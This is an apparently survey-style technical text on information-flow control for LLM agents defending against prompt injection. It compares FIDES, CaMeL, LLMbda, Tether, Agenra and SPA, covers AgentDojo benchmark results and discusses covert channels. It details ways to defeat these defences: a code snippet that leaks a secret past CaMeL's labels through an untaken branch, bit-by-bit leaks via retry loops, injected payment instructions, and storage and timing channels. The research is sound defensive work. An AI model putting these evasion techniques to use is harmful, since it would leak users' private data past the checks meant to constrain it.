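FIDES, the system by Costa and colleagues, labels every message in the context of its planner, the part of the scaffold that decides whether to query the model, call a tool or finish. The context's label combines those of its messages, and every model response inherits it. Before each tool call, the scaffold can apply two rules:

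- A consequential call runs only if the decision to make it and all its arguments are trusted.
- A call that sends data out runs only if everyone who can read the destination may also read the data.

With these rules alone, one email from a stranger would make the context untrusted and block every later consequential call. FIDES therefore stores a tool result in a hidden variable whenever adding it to the context would raise the context's label. To forward three emails as a chat message, the planner calls the mail tool, receives a variable name, and passes that name to the messaging tool. Because the emails never enter the context, a finer version of the first rule can require the call and recipient to be trusted but allow untrusted message text.

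If the planner needs information stored in a variable, it can query an isolated model whose answer must fit a fixed type. FIDES adds the type to the label, so a policy can accept a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted email and reject free text from the same email. Garby and colleagues note that FIDES was evaluated with this option off.

The integrity guarantee is the first rule itself: a consequential call can't run if untrusted text was in the context when the model chose it. For confidentiality, Costa and colleagues use a formal definition called explicit secrecy. Take the tool calls from one run, and let *g* be their combined effect on the data store. Explicit secrecy requires that

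if *d*₁ and *d*₂ agree on public data, then *g*(*d*₁) and *g*(*d*₂) agree on public data.

The definition keeps *g* fixed, so it doesn't cover what an observer learns from the agent's choice of calls. Suppose seven public variables each hold a web page about one day of the week. The planner reads a private email and sends out the page for the day the email mentions. Each page has the same contents whatever the email says, so explicit secrecy holds, but the recipient learns the day. Costa and colleagues accept this gap to keep the agent useful.

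Their pen-and-paper argument covers a short mathematical model of the planning loop, in which the language model is a deterministic function. No proof connects this model of the loop to the code they tested.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, more strictly separates planning from reading untrusted data. As Garby and colleagues describe it, a privileged model writes a program for the user's task without reading that data directly. A quarantined model reads emails and web pages, but it can only return values. An interpreter runs the program, tracks the source of each value and blocks calls that violate the policy. An injected instruction may change a value, but it normally can't add a step to the program.

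The separation fails if the program follows instructions in a file. When the agent's task was to follow a file's instructions precisely, the privileged model wrote a loop that matched each instruction to a tool. With policy checks off, an attacker who controlled the file could then choose the agent's actions.

CaMeL has no soundness theorem comparable to those for the other systems here. Its creators call formalisation a "crucial direction" for further work. In effect, its Python code is the only definition of its labelling rules, and Garby and colleagues found several leaks in it.

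### The branch not taken

An attacker could try to learn whether a user's bank balance is above a threshold by injecting an instruction to send an email if it is. This is an implicit flow, in which information leaks through a decision instead of a copy. CaMeL blocks it because its interpreter treats everything inside a condition that depends on secret data as secret.

Garby and colleagues show that an attacker can get around this with two extra variables:

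```
tmp = True
rich = True
if balance > threshold: tmp = False
if tmp: rich = False
if rich: send_email("rich!")
```

| Condition | Balance above the threshold | Balance at or below it |
|---|---|---|
| on *balance* | *tmp* becomes False and secret | skipped, so *tmp* stays True and public |
| on *tmp* | skipped, so *rich* stays True and public | *rich* becomes False and stays public |
| on *rich* | sends the email | sends nothing |

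CaMeL raises a variable's label only when an assignment runs. In both cases *rich* ends up public, although its value reveals whether the balance is above the threshold. Fenton described this problem in 1974.

The standard repair is the no-upgrade rule, which stops a program that tries to change a public variable inside a secret condition. The program now stops at the first condition if the balance is above the threshold, and otherwise finishes without sending anything. The attacker gets no email in either case, but anyone who can tell whether the program finished still learns one bit. Most information-flow methods allow a leak of that size.

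CaMeL's retry loop turns such single-bit leaks into a larger one. When the policy blocks a program, an ordinary Python loop outside the interpreter requests another attempt. The loop doesn't track labels, so each attempt starts out untainted even though it depends on earlier error messages. An attacker who can test a different property of a secret in each attempt can extract it one bit at a time. CaMeL censors the error messages to limit this leak, but this defense has no formal guarantee.

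Labels can also disappear inside the interpreter. CaMeL treats an untrusted value as trusted once it is inserted into a string literal. A scaffold that tracks labels therefore has to handle every language feature correctly and also track the code that surrounds the interpreter.

### Conversations with labels

LLMbda, the language by Garby and colleagues, puts the whole agent, including its retry loop, inside one system of labels. A program has a current conversation with the model and four basic operations on it:

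- `send` adds a prompt to the conversation.
- `recv` samples a response, parses it and runs the result, which may be code.
- `fork` evaluates an expression in a copy of the conversation, keeps the resulting value and discards the copy.
- `clear` empties the conversation.

One example gives the model detailed instructions for extracting postcodes, then forks the conversation for each of three addresses. Each query inherits the instructions, but no address can affect how the model handles the next.

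Combining `fork` with `clear` gives the separation that FIDES and CaMeL build into their architectures. To read a hostile email, a program forks the conversation, clears the copy, adds the email to it and takes back only the answer, so the email never enters the main conversation. Developers decide where to use this pattern, and the same theorem applies wherever they use it.

In the simplest examples, a label is a set that may contain U for untrusted and S for secret, so a stranger's email is labeled {U, S}. A conversation's label is the upper bound of the labels on everything the program has sent to it. The interpreter also keeps a program-counter label, which records what data influenced the decision to run the current code.

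A program may add to a conversation only if the program-counter label is no higher than the conversation's label. This is the no-upgrade rule applied to prompts. In one example, a program tells the model to remember that *x* is false. Then, if a secret is true, it tells the model that *x* is true. Finally, it asks for *x*. The interpreter stops the program when it tries to send the second message. Otherwise the conversation would be labeled secret when the secret is true and public when it is false.

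Code in a response runs with the conversation's label as its program-counter label. So once the model has read a stranger's email, every value the code computes carries at least the label {U, S}. Tools can check the labels of their arguments. For example, an `assert` in a payment tool can stop the program if the recipient's account number came from an untrusted source.

### When some runs do not finish

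Two inputs look alike to an observer if they differ only in values whose labels the observer isn't allowed to see. LLMbda can't guarantee full probabilistic noninterference for such inputs, because a label check may stop the program for one secret and let it finish for another.

Garby and colleagues first tried comparing only the runs that finish, but this turned out to be the wrong definition. The one they settled on works with incomplete distributions. Let μ(*q*) be the probability that the program finishes with visible result *q* on one input, and ν(*q*) the probability on the other. Each adds up to at most 1, and the missing part is the probability that the program doesn't finish. The two are compatible if there is some ω such that

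μ(*q*) ≤ ω(*q*) and ν(*q*) ≤ ω(*q*) for every *q*, and Σ ω(*q*) ≤ 1.

In other words, the two distributions could become equal if more runs finished. The main theorem, termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference, states that inputs that look alike always give compatible distributions. It holds for every LLMbda program that does not use endorsement. The next subsection explains this exception.

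The theorem also limits how much can leak. Suppose the program fails to finish with probability 0.02 on one input and 0.04 on the other, so μ adds up to 0.98 and ν to 0.96. Because ω is at least as large as both,

|μ(*q*) − ν(*q*)| ≤ (ω(*q*) − μ(*q*)) + (ω(*q*) − ν(*q*)).

Adding this up over all results gives at most (1 − 0.98) + (1 − 0.96) = 0.06. The statistical distance is half of the sum on the left, so

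½ Σ |μ(*q*) − ν(*q*)| ≤ (0.02 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.03.

The following invented program reaches the limit:

| | "Approve" | "Reject" | Does not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret A (μ) | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| Secret B (ν) | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| ω | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0 |

The first two columns differ by 0.04 and 0.02, and half the sum of these differences is 0.03. A definition that compared only finished runs would reject the program, because "approve" makes up 53% of them under A and 50% under B, even though this difference arises only because some runs stop.

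The bound of 0.03 leaves out what an observer learns by noticing that a run didn't finish. Including the last column makes the distance ½ (0.04 + 0.02 + 0.02) = 0.04. If A and B were equally likely beforehand, an observer who sees all three outcomes can guess the secret correctly 52% of the time after one run.

If the program always finishes, the bound is zero and the theorem gives full probabilistic noninterference. If it always finishes for one secret and never for the other, the bound is 0.5 and the observer can learn the whole bit. An attacker may be able to cause such failures on purpose, so a low failure rate in ordinary use doesn't show that the leak is small. The bound covers only one run, so an uncontrolled retry loop is dangerous.

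The proof constructs ω with a second version of the language. As soon as a computation's label becomes too secret for the observer, this version skips the computation and returns a dummy value. Skipping never makes a visible result less likely. The second version also produces the same distribution for any two inputs that look alike to the observer, because it ignores everything in which they differ. That distribution, ω, is therefore at least as large as both μ and ν, and its probabilities add up to at most 1.

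### Exceptions in one dimension

Many tasks require treating an untrusted value as trusted. In one of Garby and colleagues' examples, an agent sorts an incoming email into one of a few categories and uses the category as the subject of its reply. The category comes from a stranger's text, so the email tool would reject it. The program can make sure the value is one of *n* fixed categories, then use `endorse` to mark it as trusted. The attacker then controls at most log₂ *n* bits of the subject.

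Endorsement changes only the integrity part of a label, so {U, S} becomes {S}. A second theorem, insulated noninterference, shows that secrets keep the same protection no matter which untrusted inputs the attacker chooses or how the program endorses them.

Garby and colleagues have the developer split the set of labels into two independent parts, one that `endorse` may weaken and one that it must preserve. The second theorem guarantees nothing if everything is in the weakenable part. If that part is empty, `endorse` has no effect and the second theorem reduces to the first.

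In the mail assistant, the day from the colleague's email would carry {U, S}. Endorsing it leaves {S}, so the assistant still can't send it to the restaurant. Swapping the two parts turns endorsement into declassification, which could release the day. The theorem would then protect integrity but no longer the mail's confidentiality. A developer could limit the damage by giving mail and medical files separate secrecy marks and allowing only the mail's mark to be weakened, so that the theorem still protects the medical files.

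### The interpreter as the running scaffold

LLMbda's theorems cover the running program more fully than the other systems' theorems do. Its interpreter is a function written in Lean, the same language as the proofs. The function takes the agent's program, a limit on the number of steps, and an oracle that supplies the model's answers. In a live run, the oracle is unverified code that sends the conversation to a real model and returns the response. The proofs allow for any possible oracle, including this one. Garby and colleagues know of no earlier agent scaffold with machine-checked security theorems about the executable itself.

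The refinement paradox doesn't arise because the interpreter produces each result with the same probability as sampling the model directly would. The proofs assume that each response is an independent draw from the model's distribution, and they don't cover Lean's compiler or the network code.

Tools are a larger gap, because Garby and colleagues assume that all data sources are part of the program. Their test agent's bank tools are LLMbda functions that update a simulated account. A real mail server could behave in ways the theorem doesn't describe. Developers also have to label data sources correctly and put checks on every sensitive tool.

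Moving the retry loop inside the language stops CaMeL's leak, but an error caused by untrusted data then makes every later attempt untrusted too. The test agent, Randori, avoids this by first running its plan on artificial data, which is safe to trust, and correcting the plan until it works. Only then does it use the real account. It doesn't retry after errors in the live run, so those errors can't leak through a retry or cause it to repeat a payment.

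*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) also puts the scaffold and the model's code in one language, but it uses Haskell's type checker to reject unsafe code before it runs. In the main example, an agent may add entries to a bibliography only if they come from the DBLP database. The function that writes an entry accepts a special type of value, and only the function that fetches from DBLP can create one. A program that tries to write to the file in any other way fails the type check. Sub-agents inherit the restriction, and their parent can tighten it but not relax it.

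If the type system guarantees a property for every program it accepts, the whole agent has that property, including its retry logic. Zhou and colleagues can therefore reuse an existing Haskell library for information-flow control. But according to Garby and colleagues, the approach has no machine-checked theorem about the complete agent system.

### Verified policies and unverified surroundings

Tether and Agenra both run a policy checker written in Lean. Ordinary software around the checker determines what the agent is doing or carries out the agent's actions.

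*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) monitors shell commands, whose effects are hard to predict from their text. It runs each command on a temporary layer over the file system, traces its system calls and holds its network requests at a proxy. It then translates this activity into abstract actions such as *copy* or *upload*, and lets the file changes and network requests take effect only if the policy allows those actions.

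For example, an agent uploads a public status report, copies a sensitive inventory file over the report, and runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second, because the report now has the inventory's label. Tether can't track what a process does with data in memory, so if a process reads one file and then writes another, it treats the second file as containing data from the first.

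Sistla and colleagues proved seven invariants that hold for runs of any length under the policy used in their tests. One is that data labelled Secret never reaches a host outside the local network. Each invariant concerns a single run, and they acknowledge that Tether can't precisely guarantee noninterference or control implicit flows.

Tether's labelling rules allow information to leak through a branch that is not taken. Suppose a script reads the inventory and writes to the public report only if the first digit is 0. If the script writes, the report becomes sensitive and Tether blocks the next upload; otherwise, the report stays public and the upload succeeds. The receiving site can tell whether the digit is 0 by whether the upload arrives, although no inventory data reached it by any route the invariants cover.

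Tether runs the same policy that Sistla and colleagues verified, but they didn't prove that Tether infers the right actions from system calls. A refinement proof would have to show that a command never has an effect missing from its abstract actions. Instead, they tested this by generating random chains of file operations, carrying out each one by a randomly chosen method, and comparing the inferred labels with the correct ones. Further tests with an adversarial agent exposed gaps, such as missing support for hard links, which give one file several names. Tether's guarantees also depend on the operating-system kernel, the tracer, the file-system layer, the proxy, and Lean's proof checker, compiler and runtime.

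*Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) controls how often an agent may act and on what. It uses the example of sending the public part of a private report to Alice once. Labeling the text "public" doesn't specify who should receive it or how many times. An Agenra policy can also take the recipient's address from a designated directory, require that a particular tool produced the message, and set a quota. A compiled Lean core checks each call and deducts it from the quota before Python runs the tool, so even a failed call counts against the quota.

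Agenra's main theorem is about changing a policy without breaking existing tasks. Suppose a policy lets an agent delete files A and B once each, with a first permission that covers B and a second that covers A. If a developer widens the first permission to cover either file, deleting A uses up that permission, and the agent can no longer complete the legitimate task of deleting both files. It can also now delete A twice, which the original policy forbade.

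Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues show that certain policy changes, such as raising a quota or adding a permission at the end of the list, still allow every sequence of calls that was allowed before. They prove this with a simulation between the old and new permission counters. Unlike a refinement proof for security, the simulation doesn't rule out new sequences. Raising the quota in the report task, for instance, preserves every workflow but also allows a second message to Alice.

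A separate theorem comes closer to the idea of a release point. It assumes that the system records every dependency between values, only trusted operations may lower a label, and every outgoing message must be public. Under these conditions, every recorded path from a confidential source to an outgoing message passes through a trusted release. In the mail assistant, every recorded path from the inbox to the restaurant would pass through CHECK.

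Like explicit secrecy, this theorem covers the values that go into a message but not the model's choice among them. If the model reads the inbox and then sends one of seven public web pages, its choice of page can reveal something about the inbox. Agenra's labels show the message as depending only on public data, so the label check misses this. A history rule that requires a review between the two calls could catch it.

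Lean proofs establish a restricted form of the theorem for the deployed checker. They assume that calls happen one at a time, that the Python code for translating policies and running tools is correct, that tools declare all their effects, and that the release operation removes the private fields.

| System | Policy | What the observer can see | Theorem | Does it cover the running program? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
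| FIDES | Label rules for each tool call | Changes to public data, but not the choice of calls | Explicit secrecy | No, only a model of the planning loop |
| CaMeL | Label rules for values in a generated program | Not formally defined | None | – |
| LLMbda | Labels on all values and conversations | Results up to a given label, but not whether a run finishes | Termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference | The interpreter, but not external tools or network code |
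| Tether | Rules for inferred file and network actions | Data that reaches a host through recorded actions | Seven invariants of single runs | The policy checker, but not the inference of actions |
| Agenra | Labels, recipients, origins and quotas | Outgoing messages and their recorded sources | Preserved workflows, and release before sending | Much of the Lean core, but not the Python layer |

### Lattices with exceptions

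*Verifying Type Soundness for Nontransitive Information Flow Security* (2026) describes intransitive noninterference as controlled mediation. A theorem of this kind must specify the mediator and compare what the receiver observes in different runs.

None of the five systems does both. Agenra's theorem identifies the release operations but doesn't compare runs. LLMbda's theorem does compare runs, but any part of a program may endorse a value, so exceptions aren't confined to one place. A developer could add declassification, allow it in only one library function and reject generated code that uses it, which would make that function a release point like CHECK. But the insulated theorem would still not protect the mail, even before the function's first call. IP-security and TA-security cover that period, because they allow nothing from MAIL to affect WEB until CHECK has acted.

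A limited search of preprints up to November 2026 found no agent system that explicitly states an intransitive policy, though one may exist. The usual design is a lattice with exceptions. Shim and colleagues, for example, use a three-level lattice with outside recipients at the bottom, the agent's memory in the middle and protected records at the top. This resembles WEB, CHECK and MAIL, but the agent in the middle is not trusted to release anything, so its messages to outsiders need an exception from the owner or the checker.

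Other systems differ mainly in how they control the exceptions:

- *APPA* lets a call that falls short of the policy run only after it obtains a ruling on every gap that an authority may override.
- Zhang's Agent libOS relies on single-use approvals, but doesn't claim to stop untrusted text from redirecting the agent.
- *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) requires at least two independent sources before a remembered item can gain authority.
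- *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) covers two agents that share a file. If one agent reads sensitive data and writes to the file, another agent that has read it can't use the network until an authorised redaction or declassification lowers the file's label.

The file-sharing rule is similar to the mail assistant's policy, but its proof sketch follows labels through a single run. The sketch shows that the scaffold blocks the second agent's request, but not that an outside observer learns nothing.

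Some work deliberately aims for less than noninterference. *PACE* (2026) uses probabilistic noninterference as a standard for comparison and says that its own system doesn't meet it. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) enforces policies when the agent calls tools but doesn't secure messages between agents, which an intransitive policy for several sub-agents would have to control.

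Some other work contains parts of a refinement argument. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) compares an agent with a simpler reference agent. If the reference never calls a tool, a single permitted call to that tool can be enough to show that the real agent lacks the required integrity. If the reference's plan calls the tool only once, two calls can be enough. This resembles the refinement rule that an implementation may do only what its specification allows, but the comparison aims to limit the influence of untrusted input.

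*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) defines an agent as a function of its own slice of the system's state and an oracle. The agent can't see other agents' slices or receive messages from them directly. This definition is close to the function F(*c*, *r*) in the proof for the mail assistant, and the slices could serve as the domains' read lists. But the definition lets all agents share one oracle, so an intransitive proof would also need to show that MAIL's private data can't influence the oracle's answers to WEB.

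## Benchmark tests of agents with information-flow control

Benchmarks measure how many ordinary tasks an agent still completes under its security rules, and how many known attacks succeed. A proof alone doesn't show that an agent is useful, because a scaffold that refuses every tool call would satisfy any of these theorems.

### AgentDojo

Researchers have tested FIDES, CaMeL and LLMbda's agent Randori on AgentDojo, a benchmark by Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) that simulates an office workspace, a Slack account, a travel service and a bank. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill described in a file. Each attack tries to make the agent do something harmful, such as send money to the attacker, through instructions planted where an outsider could plausibly write, such as in an email or a hotel review.

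The benchmark pairs each user task with each attack goal in the same application. The banking application has 16 tasks and 9 goals, giving 144 cases. The first version had 629 cases in all. Later versions have 14 workspace goals instead of 6, bringing the total to 949. Some of the new goals, which involve stealing data in bulk, came from *agentdojo inspect*, a US government version that also fixed errors in the tasks.

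AgentDojo reports three scores:

- benign utility, the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack;
- utility under attack, the share of cases in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects;
- attack success rate, the share of cases in which the attacker's goal is met.

AgentDojo uses ordinary code to compute scores from the agent's answer and the state of the simulated application. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too. They also intended people to add new attacks to AgentDojo, since it is easy to build a defence that stops a fixed set of attacks and little else.

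### FIDES

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on all four applications with OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1, and averaged the results over five runs. They compared it with a basic planner that puts every tool result into its context. The table gives benign utility in percent, with policy checks off or on.

| Application | Basic, off (GPT-4o) | Basic, on (GPT-4o) | FIDES, off (GPT-4o) | FIDES, on (GPT-4o) | FIDES, on (o1) |
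|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 63.5 | 59.0 | 64.5 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 50.0 | 41.0 | 68.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 65.0 | 52.5 | 56.2 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 63.8 | 47.6 | 54.3 |

The checks lowered the basic planner's results much more than FIDES's, except in travel, where the policy allows many tools to run on untrusted data. With GPT-4o and the checks off, FIDES's results varied by up to 10.8 points, so the smaller differences in the table may be noise.

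In the security tests, the injected text also named the tools the agent should call. With GPT-4o and no checks, AgentDojo counted 160 successful attacks against the basic planner and 23 against FIDES. With checks on, it counted 3 against FIDES, but Costa and colleagues inspected them and found that none was a real success.

The labels in this test were unusually good because Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if some AgentDojo attack used it. A developer who doesn't know where attacks will come from may fail to mark a field that an attacker can use.

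The utility scores contain errors too. In one banking task, the agent has to find the price of a New Year's gift. A planner that couldn't read the transaction descriptions guessed correctly, because only one payment was dated 1 January.

### Randori and CaMeL

Garby and colleagues tested Randori on the banking tasks only, with three models. They ran each of the 16 tasks three times without an attack and each of the 144 attack cases three times. They also reran CaMeL with two of the models. Many of CaMeL's attack runs didn't finish, and the table includes only those that did. The ± figures are 95% confidence intervals.

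| System | Model | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 (75% ± 18.9) | 430 of 432 |
| Randori | Qwen3.7-plus | 36 of 48 (75% ± 20.0) | 432 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 (64.6% ± 22.0) | 432 of 432 |
| CaMeL, checks off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 (66.7% ± 23.4) | 239 of 240 |
| CaMeL, checks off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 (70.8% ± 21.4) | 378 of 382 |
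| CaMeL, checks on | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 (37.5% ± 26.6) | 231 of 231 |
| CaMeL, checks on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 (37.5% ± 26.6) | 357 of 357 |

Two attacks succeeded in Randori's 1,296 attacked runs. Randori's utility was about the same as CaMeL's with the checks off, and turning the checks on roughly halved CaMeL's utility. With only 16 tasks, however, the intervals are so wide that Randori and CaMeL without checks could differ by 20 points. The halving is better supported, because it appeared with both models on the same tasks.

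Randori gets much of its utility from endorsement, which lets its generated code mark chosen untrusted data as trusted. When Garby and colleagues turned endorsement off, completed tasks fell from 36 to 30 with Qwen and from 31 to 26 with MiMo. Randori also implements only some of CaMeL's policies, so the comparison involves different rules as well as different ways of enforcing them.

The scores leave out some of the work of setting up such an agent. CaMeL's model writes code to process a tool's output before seeing any of that output, so it needs a description of the format. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several agents, had to add these descriptions to every tool in two benchmarks to get reasonable utility.

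### How an attack can succeed without contradicting a theorem

Both successful attacks on Randori were repeats of one case. The user asks the agent to read a text file and make the payment it describes, but the attacker has replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Randori's code endorsed the contents and paid. LLMbda's main theorem excludes programs that use endorsement, and its second theorem protects secrets but not the choice of payee, so the payment contradicts neither. With endorsement off, the label check blocks this attack, but it would also block a genuine bill, because both files come from the same source and would have the same label.

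An attack can also succeed through a flow that the policy allows. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) tested TACIT, which uses Scala's type system to control what an agent's code may do. Its one recorded failure was a travel task in which the attacker had planted a recommendation for hotel B in the reviews of hotel A. The agent booked hotel A, as the user had asked, and then quoted the reviews. AgentDojo counted the attack as successful because the answer contained hotel B's name, but the agent had broken no rule, since the policy lets public reviews reach the user. According to Garby and colleagues, one of the two successful attacks in CaMeL's original evaluation was of this kind, and the other was a payment that followed a document's instructions.

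AgentDojo sometimes miscounts successful attacks. One Slack attack tries to make the agent invite an outsider, and the benchmark counts it as successful as soon as the agent calls the invitation tool, even if the policy then blocks the call.

The tests agree with the proofs to the extent that, in these studies, no attack the researchers confirmed by hand got past an enforced rule. The remaining attack successes result from what the policy permits or from how the benchmark counts them.

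### Label creep

The basic planner's fall from 93.3% to 20.0% in Slack shows what strict labelling does to an agent with a single context. If the context starts with label *L*₀ and the agent reads data with labels *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ, the context's label becomes

*L*ₙ = *L*₀ ⊔ *a*₁ ⊔ … ⊔ *a*ₙ,

where ⊔ is the least upper bound. Each read can leave the label as it was or make it stricter, but never relax it. One secret in the context therefore restricts everything the agent derives from it afterwards, including text that has nothing to do with the secret. This is called label creep.

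*APPA* proves that a label consisting of a set of permitted readers and a level of trust can become stricter at most |*U*| + |*T*| − 1 times, where |*U*| is the number of possible readers and |*T*| the number of trust levels. With ten colleagues as possible readers and two trust levels, eleven reads that each make the label stricter leave the agent with untrusted data that nobody may receive. Once the label is too strict for a call, reading more data can't unblock the call.

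An unnecessary read can cause an agent to fail a task. In one Slack task, FIDES with GPT-4o fetched the list of channels although the user had already named the right one. The list counted as untrusted, and the task failed.

The mail assistant limits label creep by giving its domains separate prompts. MAIL can read a hundred private emails without changing what WEB may send, because WEB receives only the day that CHECK releases. Agents that work in a single context need another way to limit label creep.

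More precise rules can let an agent complete more tasks. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested two policies on AgentDojo, using the same enforcement system, GPT-4o and the benchmark's built-in defence. The agent completed 33.2% of tasks under the FIDES policy and 62.5% under a policy with separate rules for individual actions and arguments. With the built-in defence alone, it completed 83.7%. A utility figure therefore reflects the particular policy and model as much as the enforcement method.

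### Dropping the labels of inputs that made no difference

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, propose keeping only the labels of documents that influenced the answer. Suppose an agent has read a public web page and a private email, and has written an answer. Their method works as follows:

1. Remove the documents with the stricter label, in this case the email.
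2. Measure how likely the model finds its original answer with and without them.
3. If the answer fits the smaller context almost as well, within a tolerance λ, run the model again on that context alone.
4. Return the new answer with the more permissive label.

In tests on agent conversations, the method gave a more permissive label than the baseline in over 85% of cases. Across three datasets, it found exactly the right label in at least 75% of cases and improved the label in at least 50%. The tests did not measure how many more tasks an agent could finish with these labels.

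The search assumes that adding documents never makes the original answer less likely. When that is false, the method may miss a more permissive label, which reduces utility but not security. The second run protects the email because the model writes the new answer without it.

The guarantee is still weaker than that of strict labelling, because the label depends on the email's contents. If the email affected the answer, the answer keeps its private label and the scaffold blocks the message; otherwise the scaffold sends it. An outsider who sees whether the message arrives can therefore learn whether the email affected the answer, even though the message contains nothing from the email.

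### Disposable branches

*APPA* moves risky reading into a branch, which is a temporary copy of the agent. The branch starts with the parent's conversation and label, reads the untrusted page, and returns its findings in a format the parent fixed beforehand. The format may include yes-or-no values, bounded numbers and choices from a list, but no free text. The scaffold then discards the branch's conversation, so the parent's label need not change.

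The main test was Bench-Corp, a set of 20 office scenarios created for the paper. With three different models, APPA completed 176, 179 and 180 out of 200 runs each, and no attack succeeded in any of the 600 runs. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the model that completed 176, removing the branches cut the completion rate from 88% to 56.5%. Removing APPA's suggestions for fixing a blocked call cut it to 35%. No attack succeeded in either case, so in this test the two features affected only how many runs were completed.

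Two set-ups based on FIDES did much worse on Bench-Corp, with 36–46% utility and 26–35% attack success. But their policies left out rules that the scenarios depend on, such as those specifying the exact recipient and the required order of steps, so the result is weak evidence about FIDES itself. On AgentThreatBench, which other researchers created, APPA completed 64.2–76.7% of runs and again let no attack through in 720 runs. With the model DeepSeek V4 Flash, both FIDES set-ups completed more runs than APPA but also let some attacks through.

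A hostile page can still make the branch return a false value that the format allows, so the developer has to decide whether to trust that value. For private data, the developer also has to limit the number of branches, as with CHECK's releases. According to the paper, exceptions need authorisation and leave a record, but this guarantee is not general noninterference.

### Planning before reading

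In *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), the planner writes a complete plan before any tool runs. A checker follows the labels through the whole plan and rejects it if any step could break a rule. The planner never receives a tool's output. Later requests can reuse stored results, but the planner receives only a description of each one, so a hostile invoice saved on Monday can't inject instructions into Tuesday's plan.

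SPA keeps more of the guarantee than the other two approaches. Its checker examines both branches of every conditional, and a variable set inside a conditional can't be used after it. The two-variable trick that defeats CaMeL's labels can't be written in SPA's plan language. However, SPA's planner can't revise a plan after seeing what the tools return.

Girrens and Wang tested SPA with a small model, gpt-5.4-nano, on 97 tasks without attacks and 949 with attacks. They also turned the AgentDojo tasks into conversations of two to five requests, in which later requests depend on the results of earlier ones.

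| Test | Flow checks | Benign utility | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single requests | off | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| Single requests | on | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Conversations | off | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Conversations | on | 35.3% | 0.2% |

With checks on, SPA still reuses earlier results. Later plans retrieved the stored result they needed in 89.9% of the cases where it existed. But SPA doesn't recover the utility lost to integrity rules. About 53% of single-request runs ended because the checker rejected the plan, usually for passing untrusted tool output to an action that required trusted input. In two of the conversations that AgentDojo counted as successful attacks, the checker had already rejected the plan.

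A stricter mode also hides the descriptions of the installed tools, since a malicious tool's description could mislead the planner. In that mode, utility on single requests fell to 6.7%. Most runs failed because SPA couldn't match the tools in the plan to real ones.

### What a perfect score leaves open

Newer models resist most of AgentDojo's published attacks even without a defence. *APPA* skips the benchmark because frontier models with no defence already had an attack success rate of 0%. In the CaMeL reruns with checks off, only 5 of 622 completed attacks succeeded. The checks therefore prevented very few of these attacks, and they halved utility. But the US and UK governments' AI institutes have developed better attacks that aren't public, according to Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*. An attacker can also design an attack for a particular agent.

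Many attacks also fail for reasons unrelated to labels. Garby and colleagues found that in 97 of the 144 banking cases, the plan for the user's task would never call the tools that the attack needs. Any agent that plans before it reads should stop most of these attacks with or without label checks, so only the other 47 cases really test the checks.

Running those 47 cases three times gives 141 runs but not 141 independent tests. If an agent stops all *n* independent attacks, the lower end of the 95% interval that Garby and colleagues use is

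*n* / (*n* + 1.96²),

which is 92.4% for *n* = 47. APPA's 1,320 runs without a successful attack reuse 44 task designs, and the same formula gives about 92% for 44. Both figures also assume that future attacks will resemble the ones in the test.

Test results and proofs differ most sharply on CaMeL. With its checks on, CaMeL stopped all 588 completed attacks, but it still has the leaks that Garby and colleagues found in its handling of branches and in its retry loop. AgentDojo's scores don't reveal such leaks because they are based on whether the attacker's goal was met, not on comparisons of runs with different secrets.

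A test for leaks would run the agent twice, changing only the secret, and compare everything an outsider could see. A difference that chance couldn't explain would show a leak, but finding none would be evidence only about the secrets and programs tested. LLMbda's theorem covers every program that doesn't use endorsement.

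## Channels that the proofs do not cover

A noninterference proof compares only what its model lets each domain observe. In the mail assistant, WEB observes the contents of *page* and *outgoing*. If WEB could also measure how long MAIL took to answer, the proof would still hold, but WEB could learn something about the mail. Young (2020), in *Covert Channels and Non-Interference*, notes that the definition becomes stricter as the observer can see more. For example, if the observer can see the system clock, a system in which one program can signal to another through the clock no longer satisfies the definition.

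### Lampson's confinement problem

In 1973, Butler Lampson asked how an operating system could ensure that a program working on private data didn't pass the data on. *Time Protection* (2018) calls this confinement problem one of the oldest in operating-systems research. To solve it, the system has to control every means of communication the program could use, including covert channels, which nobody designed for communication.

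*Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of covert channel. In a side channel, an attacker extracts a secret from a program that leaks it unintentionally. Other covert channels need an insider that sends the secret on purpose. A prompt injection can turn MAIL's model into such an insider, so a scaffold must account for the second, harder case.

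Researchers usually distinguish channels by where the secret bit is:

- A storage channel puts the bit in the system's state, so the receiver needs no clock. In one of Young's examples, a private process can create files in a directory, and a public process can list the files but not read them. The private process sends a bit by creating a file called *0bit* or *1bit*.
- A timing channel puts the bit in when events happen. On the operating system KVM/370, a process could use its whole turn on the processor or give it up at once, and the next process could read the difference from the clock.
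- A termination channel puts the bit in whether a computation finishes. LLMbda's main theorem allows this leak, and an uncontrolled retry loop can repeat it.

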